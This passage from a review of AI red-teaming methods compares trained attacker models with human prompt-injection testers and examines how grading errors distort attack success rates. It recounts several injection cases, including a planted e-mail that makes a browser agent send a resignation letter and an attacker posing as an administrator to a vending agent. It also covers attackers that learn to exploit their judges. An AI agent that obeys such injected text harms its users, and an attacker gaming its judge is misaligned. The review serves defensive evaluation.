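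*TriPlay-RL* gives the most direct comparison between rewarding variety and changing the opponent. With repeated rounds of mutual training and a penalty for similar attacks, its attacker had a diversity score of 0.588. The score fell to 0.514 without the penalty and to 0.156 without the repeated rounds, so the changing opponent increased diversity far more than the penalty did in that system. Self-RedTeam provides similar evidence, since its attacks lost variety against a fixed defender even though the attacker was rewarded for staying close to thousands of different requests.

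Repairs and resets do not direct the attacker toward kinds of failure it has never produced. Repairs lower the reward for familiar attacks, so a rare success stands out more easily. But the attacker still has to write that attack at least once, and the judge has to recognise the failure.

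## Comparisons with human testers and with unfamiliar attacks

Perera and colleagues checked which known software bugs a search missed. Red teams cannot do the same for a large commercial model because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail. The practical alternative is to compare the search with a second one that works differently, usually one done by a group of people. Any failure that only the people find is one the first search missed.

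When OpenAI published Beutel and colleagues' work in 2024, it wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Its more recent results are much stronger.

### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. In each scenario, an AI agent is partway through a task, such as checking e-mail, and the attacker controls one piece of the material the agent will read. The scenarios and malicious goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

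Training explains only part of this lead. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model from which they trained GPT-Red. It did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could first test drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. Training made a clearer difference in a separate test with ten unfamiliar tasks that each involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

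These results are evidence that trained attackers can do more than repeat familiar attacks. An attacker that had only memorised successful texts from its training scenarios should have done badly in new ones. GPT-Red also produced a class of attack that was new to its makers, in which the attack text imitates the target's private reasoning.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives similar evidence from an earlier attacker, a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. In one attack, a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI does not say how many strategies its human testers found that the model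 missed, so the comparison covers only what the testers missed.

GPT-Red's strategy of writing fake reasoning was new to its developers, but people also found it. Competitors in the public contest used it in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the organisers identified. Wallace and colleagues describe their discovery as independent and credit another research team with finding the same attack at around the same time.

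A familiar trick can also work in an unfamiliar setting. GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. It got the price changed by posing as a trusted administrator, and Climbing the Hill relied on the same kind of claim of authority.

As Wallace and colleagues caution, there may still be classes of attack that only people find. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, on images and on forbidden advice. The competition allowed the attacker only one insertion, so the 84% figure does not indicate how well GPT-Red would do in a long conversation.

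### The people behind the 13%

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* It offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, a competitor had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Competitors succeeded 8,648 times.

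Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, but at least one person broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%). Every other model, including GPT-5.1, failed in a larger share of the scenarios it faced. The 13% in OpenAI's comparison is therefore probably the average success rate of human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person could break. The technical paper also describes the comparison as one of average success rates. Counting a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded would narrow GPT-Red's lead, perhaps considerably.

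The competitors also had narrow habits. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, each telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The crowd also divided its attempts very unevenly between strategies. About half of all attempts offered some justification for the harmful action, and 3.5% of these succeeded. Fewer than 0.6% of attempts switched between languages, and 1.9% of those succeeded. People therefore tried justifications almost 90 times as often as changes of language, although the success rate was less than twice as high. These figures are approximate, because a language model assigned the strategy labels and one attempt could have several, but a group of people can still neglect a kind of attack that works,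 much as a trained attacker does.

### Contests with other results

People did better than an automated search in an earlier contest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The search used a language model to rewrite earlier attacks, then used scores to choose which versions to develop further. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario.

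Much of the human advantage may have come from the number of people involved. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues think more runs would have helped it considerably. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

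The search did not appear to find any completely new strategy. It tried encodings, other languages, fake system logs and different text formats, all of which people had already described in research papers or online. Unlike GPT-Red, it had not been trained at large scale as an attacker, which may partly explain the different result.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attempts by users of Crucible, a collection of red-teaming challenges, and finds higher success rates for automated attacks. Purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9% of the time, and mixtures of automated and manual work 63.1%. Automation had an advantage of 37 percentage points even for techniques usually associated with human creativity, such as inventive prompt injections. But the users chose their own methods, and those who wrote programs may have been more skilled, or may have automated an attack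 only after working out by hand what was likely to succeed.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the clearest example of people finding an unexpected failure. Outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked during spoken conversations. A list of harmful requests would not have directed an attacker model to test for this, and a judge that read only transcripts would not have detected it.

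### GPT-5.6 on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A red team can also check a repair by trying attacks that were not part of it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the results depend heavily on which attacks it then faced:

| Test | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | More than 96% |
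| Old human attacks from the competition | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Attacks and scenarios held out of training | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |

An indirect injection is hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6 had average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

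Wallace and colleagues designed the held-out tests to be hard. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area, such as web search, and every task that involved an agent writing code.

This selection would produce a large gap even if the model had no special weakness to unfamiliar attacks. Suppose one in 200 of an attacker's attempts is strong, and the model fails on 10% of the strong ones and none of the rest. Its failure rate is 0.05% over all attempts but 10% on a test of only strong attempts. Some of the tests also contain ambiguous tasks or wrong labels, which can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

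Even so, GPT-5.6 failed on 11% to almost half of the attacks in the held-out sets, which suggests its training protects it best against attacks like those it has seen. Its resistance to the held-out attacks rose during training, so some of the protection carried over. But a developer should not treat a low failure rate against the attacker that supplied the training data as an estimate of the failure rate against other attackers.

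GPT-Red also generated the strong attacks in the held-out test, so the gap shows only how well a repair for one set of known attacks works against another. To find what GPT-Red misses, OpenAI would need attacks that GPT-Red is unlikely to generate.

The old human attacks come closest to this, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But old attacks are a weak test of a new model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, most of them first written against less robust models, and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5%. But people who could adapt their attacks to Opus 4.5 had broken it in more than a third of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues saw a larger difference with GPT-5 Mini, where a standard fixed attack never worked and their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A better test of GPT-5.6 would let skilled people attack it directly, with as much feedback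 as GPT-Red had.

### What testers are asked to look for

People also miss failures that nobody has asked them to look for. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who red-team generative AI. Few used research on users to decide which harms to test for, so they could easily overlook problems that matter to users but not to security specialists. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available.

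Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how instructions direct the search for failures. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. For example, some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk, and definitions of harm ranged from detailed to absent. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same type of harm under almost entirely different instructions.

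They then ran a simulation to measure the effect of these differences. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same attacker model followed each version and wrote 100 attacks against each of five targets, or 22,500 in total. After discarding faulty responses, they had 20,812 results.

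| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Included examples | 21.7% |
| Had no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined harm explicitly | 15.1% |
| Did not define harm | 18.7% |

The effect of more detail varied with the kind of harm. Naming a specific harm raised the success rate from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm, but lowered it from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to people's autonomy. Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones.

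Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target (1.31). They conclude that a low count of some kind of failure may reflect the exercise's instructions as much as the model, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that testers were never asked to look for.

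The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, so the evidence for its effect is stronger than the evidence for the effects of examples and definitions. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, and other differences between the sets could explain their apparent effects. The main patterns appeared again when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks. But every attacker in the simulation was a language model, and people may respond differently to the same wording.

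The simulation also measured success but not coverage. Examples may raise success by giving the attacker a pattern to copy, but copying could narrow the search. This happened slightly when Perez and colleagues put earlier questions into their attacker's prompt. Wallace and colleagues report that examples or general advice about strategy readily change how GPT-Red attacks, so a red team could also use instructions to widen the search by directing it to a neglected method, once somebody had thought of one.

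### Failures outside the contest

The competition's organisers set the harmful action, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the agent's task. The attacker could influence the agent only once per attempt, and the organisers asked for separate safety filters to be switched off. GPT-Red faced the same kind of scenario in OpenAI's copy of the contest. The human attackers and GPT-Red were therefore looking for new ways to cause failures that somebody had already described, and neither could have earned credit for noticing a different kind of failure, such as GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice.

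An open-ended exercise would allow such discoveries but would be harder to score. If one side reported 40 versions of the same weakness and the other reported three unrelated weaknesses, someone would have to decide which were distinct and how serious each was.

Success rates also do not show which failures each side found. Even if the 84% and 13% were shares of the same scenarios, the people might have broken only scenarios that GPT-Red also broke, and so added nothing. Because the two shares total only 97%, the people might instead have broken only scenarios that GPT-Red did not, which would be most of the ones it missed. A list of who broke each scenario would show the overlap, which could also help estimate how many failures both sides missed.

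That estimate is least reliable when GPT-Red and the human testers search for failures in similar ways. GPT-Red started from a model trained on human writing, and many human testers start from published techniques. A kind of failure nobody has written about may therefore be hard for both to find, no matter how much their success rates differ.

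## Judges that overlook failures, and estimates of failures never found

A comparison between GPT-Red and human testers can include only the failures that a judge records. In a single round of testing, the judge's mistakes make the failure count too high or too low. If an attacker model is learning from the judge's verdicts, its mistakes also change which attacks the model writes next.

### How judge errors steer an attacker

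Suppose an untrained attacker writes three kinds of attack equally often. Fictional framing makes the target fail 60% of the time, but the judge recognises only one in twenty of these failures. Direct requests succeed 20% of the time, and the judge recognises nine in ten of those failures. Vague questions about computer security never draw a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of the replies. The ideal attacker under a KL penalty writes each kind in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the recorded success rate. With β = 0.1, training has this effect:

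| Kind of attack | True success rate | Recorded success rate | Share of attacks after training | Share with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 60% | 3% | 5% | 98% |
| Direct request | 20% | 18% | 22% | 2% |
| Vague security question | 0% | 30% | 73% | 0.2% |

Training raises the recorded success rate from 17% to 26%, while the true success rate falls from 27% to 7%. At β = 0.01, only about two attacks in a trillion would use fictional framing, the target's greatest weakness. With a perfect judge, coverage would still be narrow, but the attacker would at least concentrate on a real failure that the developer could fix.

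A person can discard false alarms from a finished list of results, but false alarms during training also use up tests. If the judge in this example raised no false alarms but still missed the fictional failures, the trained attacker's true success rate would be 24% instead of 7%. A real example is the malware attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues trained, which learned to exploit its detector.

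### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies from language models. The majority considered 270 replies harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose models given brief grading instructions. The counts in the table are calculated from Gao's reported error rates.

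| Judge | Replies flagged | Harmful replies among them | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 254 |

A red team that used Qwen2.5-7B as its judge would have reported an attack success rate of 8% when the true rate was 45%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have helped them. The classifier did far better, but the test suited it because the replies came from the set HarmBench's developers had used to validate it.

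The same classifier, StrongREJECT, did much worse in a second study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT had judged harmful and counted as successful attacks, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues then tried four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and 58% when it was Gemma 27B. Guessing would have been right half the time. The judges would probably do better in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the test, which removed the plain refusals that judges handle easily. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed as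 harmless, so the study does not measure how many failures it missed.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly record at least one false success in 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful).

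Using several judges only partly solves the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the other judges had got wrong.

Misses can also cluster in particular kinds of attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 128 as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliance but still agreed with the reference on 78% of the replies, because most were obvious refusals.

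Across this set and a similar one from Qwen2.5 7B, the reference judge recorded 41 successful attacks that used fictional framing. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both missed all 41, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recorded 37. Of 108 successful attacks that phrased the request as a question about the past, Llama 3.1 8B recorded three and Gemma 2 9B none. The grading instructions described evasion partly as deflecting into fiction, which may have led the smaller models to judge replies by style instead of content.

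The reference judge is also a language model and probably missed some failures too. Four people labelled 188 of the replies, and their labels implied compliance rates of 27% and 28% for the two sets, compared with the reference judge's 17% and 15% on the same replies. Bin Safi tested only judges that answered with a single label, and no classifiers trained for the task.

These errors could determine which habits a trained attacker develops. The attackers trained by Tava and by Bullwinkel and colleagues came to rely on fiction under judges that gave them credit for it. With Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the same training would probably have steered them away from fiction, and the transcripts would have contained little sign that fiction worked.

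Correcting the overall success rate doesn't solve this problem. The true number of failures is the number flagged, multiplied by the judge's precision and divided by its recall. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, this gives 50 × 0.94 / 0.174, or 270, the correct number. But if the judge's recall is zero for one kind of attack, it records no successes of that kind to scale up, and the corrected total doesn't show which kind is missing.

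### Estimating the chance of something new

Even a perfect judge can assess only the tests that somebody runs. Alan Turing, while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, developed a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test will show a new failure mode is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of failure modes seen exactly once. To see why, pick any of the n tests and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed a new mode only if no other test had shown the same one, and this is true of exactly f₁ of the tests.

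Suppose 2,000 tests produce 300 failures, which a red team sorts into 40 modes. If 12 of these modes occurred only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new mode is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. This estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the failures. With seven broad modes, each seen many times, the estimate would be zero. If every wording counted as a separate mode, it could be as high as 300/2,000, or 15%.

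*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats each input as a captured animal and each path through the software's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for 12 hours without causing a crash. It ran 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about seven in a million. Any crash would have to be on a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most that high. Twelve hours later, the limit had fallen to about eight in ten million.

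A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths as approximately f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours f₂ was 70, which implied about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a total of about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was nearly a fifth too high. At around six hours, by contrast, the count had seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but the fuzzer then suddenly began to reach many more paths.

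Böhme states three conditions that also matter for red-teaming. The estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. They assume its chance of reaching each path stays roughly constant, and they depend on the software that monitors each run to recognise a failure. An attacker model violates all three if it never writes a certain kind of attack, learns as it goes and relies on a faulty judge.

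### Why a collapsed attacker seems thorough

The Good–Turing estimate applies to the proposal distribution behind the tests. In the earlier example of a familiar failure mode F and an unfamiliar one U, the search that sampled by p·f finds about 490 failures in 1,000 tests, and in nearly every run, all of them are in F. In that case no mode would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. This is nearly correct for the search, whose next test has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a failure in U, but a user's next input has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering one.

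Training adds another problem because it keeps changing the proposal distribution. Suppose an attacker's first 1,000 attacks include 20 failure modes that appear once each, which gives an estimate of 2%. If its next 99,000 attacks all repeat one familiar trick, the estimate falls to 0.02%. The attacker then seems to have found nearly every failure mode, although the extra attacks revealed nothing new about the target.

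Software testers have found another way in which a search that learns can make the estimate too low. When a fuzzer finds a new path, it can use that input as a starting point for reaching neighbouring paths, so errors become easier to find as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the standard estimates are therefore far too low for fuzzers guided by such feedback. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk they had promised. The paper proposes estimates that allow for this effect, but these would not necessarily help with a collapsing attacker, which becomes less able to reach new failures.

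A search that avoids repetition causes the opposite error. Böhme excludes tools that systematically follow a different path with each input, because they find each path only once, however few remain. An attacker with a strong novelty reward could have a milder form of this problem. It would find many failure modes only once because its training discouraged repeats, and the estimate of how many remained would be too high.

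A red team can avoid both distortions by stopping the training, drawing fresh attacks from the frozen attacker and using only those for the estimate. It could also do the same with the untrained attacker and compare the results. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) planned a similar comparison between fuzzers with and without feedback, to test whether feedback makes the estimates too low. An estimate made this way is valid for the frozen attacker, but it does not describe what users will encounter.

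### Sampling from users

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction, f₁/n, to problems that people encounter while using a trial version of a program. Each report is a draw from the population of users, so a defect that affects many people appears many times. They show that, on average, f₁/n is at least as large as the true chance that the next report involves an undiscovered defect.

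The estimate is an upper limit only on average, and a developer has just one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated defects.

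The method requires independent reports that reflect how many people encountered each defect. An ordinary bug database is unsuitable because people tend to file each bug once, however many users it affects. A chatbot's developer could sample real conversations instead, but would need a judge that recognises failures in them. The conversations would also stop being independent if thousands of people copied a jailbreak that had spread online. The estimate gives a cosmetic fault the same weight as a dangerous one if they affect equally many people, so it cannot replace a search for rare, severe failures.

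### Overlap between two attackers

*Capture–recapture* estimates the total number of failure modes from two separate searches. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used the overlap between independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program contains. Suppose one attacker finds 40 failure modes, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second attacker found 24 of the first one's 40 modes, or 60%. If it was equally likely to find any mode, its 30 modes should also be about 60% of the total, so the total is

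40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together, the attackers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different modes, which suggests that they missed only four.

This estimate assumes that the two attackers find failure modes independently. Attackers with the same blind spots violate that assumption. Suppose the target has 100 failure modes, but half of them appear only in long conversations and both attackers write single messages. Neither attacker can find those 50 modes, so they don't affect the overlap, and the estimate is still 50.

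The estimate can be just as wrong when both attackers have some chance of finding every failure mode. Suppose each attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 easy modes and a 10% chance of finding each of 70 hard ones. On average, each finds 27 easy modes and 7 hard ones, 34 in all, and about 24 of the easy modes and one of the hard ones are found by both. The estimated total is then 34 × 34 / 25, or about 46. The attackers have found 43 different modes between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about three, when they actually missed 57.

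Two attackers trained from the same model with the same reward would probably find the same easy failure modes, so a large overlap between their findings is weak evidence of good coverage. Sharing a judge also weakens this evidence, because any failure the judge overlooks is missing from both lists. Giving each attacker its own judge may not be enough, because different judges can make the same errors, as in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

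If the two attackers specialise in different failures, the estimate will be too high. If the same lists of 40 and 30 shared only six modes, the estimated total would be 200. A red team that deliberately pairs an automated attacker with people who work differently should expect less overlap and a higher estimate. The formula is no more accurate in this case, even though the pairing is a better way to find failures.

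### Forecasting failures from a small test

The estimates so far depend on counting failures. *Forecasting* methods also use tests the target passed, by measuring how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that a prompt will draw a particular unwanted reply. This probability can be well above zero even if the target refuses every time someone tries the prompt.

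They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the most dangerous prompts, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests a straight-line relationship,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score ψ or higher. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of working, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under this formula, it shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about 1.7% of the time.

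The main experiments tested 2024 versions of Claude with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the chance that it would produce any useful answer.

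A forecast could also guide a red team's search. Jones and colleagues used one to choose between a cheap attacker model that could write many prompts and a stronger one that could write fewer. Following the forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 cases, against 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

All of this assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that users do not adapt to the target, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do. The forecast also assumes that the ten highest scores reveal the shape of the whole tail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick unlike the rest and works half the time. A test of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing no such prompt, while a set of 90,000 would almost certainly contain one. If the test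 contains none, the forecast is based entirely on more familiar prompts.

Other methods guide the search towards severe failures while estimating how probable they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts from a fixed distribution and keep those with the most severe results. They then generate variations with results at least as severe, and repeat. If the search keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and 20% of the final prompts pass the chosen threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt from the original distribution passes it is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

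This method used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long replies. Length suits the method because the search can progress from fairly long replies to very long ones. A failure with no milder version would give it no such intermediate results to guide it. The prompts were artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

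*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the chance that a given prompt will produce a harmful reply, using 500 samples for chances of around 1 in 10,000. This could reveal that a prompt is dangerous even if it has not yet produced a harmful reply, but only after someone has written the prompt.

### What a red-teaming report would need to disclose

An attack success rate contains none of the information that these estimates require. Most of it already exists in a red team's records:

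| What to disclose | What readers could then judge |
|---|---|
| Where the test inputs came from, and which kinds the design ruled out | Which failure modes the search could not have found |
| The number of tests, the number of failures in each mode, and the rule for sorting them | How many modes appeared only once, and whether a few dominated |
| Which tests came from a fixed distribution, and which from an attacker that was still learning | Whether a Good–Turing estimate is valid, and for which inputs |
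| Which modes each attacker or group of people found | How much the searches overlapped |
| The judge's errors for each kind of attack, as measured by people | Which failures it might have overlooked or invented |
| How a repaired target fared against attacks from a different method | Whether the first method had missed weaknesses |

Finding the judge's misses takes the most extra work, because someone has to read tests the judge recorded as passes. If 1% of the passes are failures, a random sample of 300 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size from each kind of attack would be more useful than one large sample, which could come mostly from one common kind. Gao recommends that papers report a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled replies from the same data.

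Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures, including the judge's exact version, its full instructions and how many times it used each label. The label counts are easy to publish and can expose a serious fault. For Llama 3.1 8B, counts of 180 evasions and no compliance would have been a reason to read the responses labelled as evasions.

These estimates do not require the text of any attack, which developers may hesitate to publish because it would help attackers. Bin Safi released each judge's label for each reply but restricted access to the replies. A red team could do the same by publishing a table that lists every test by number, with the attacker that wrote it, the judge's verdict and a code for the failure mode.
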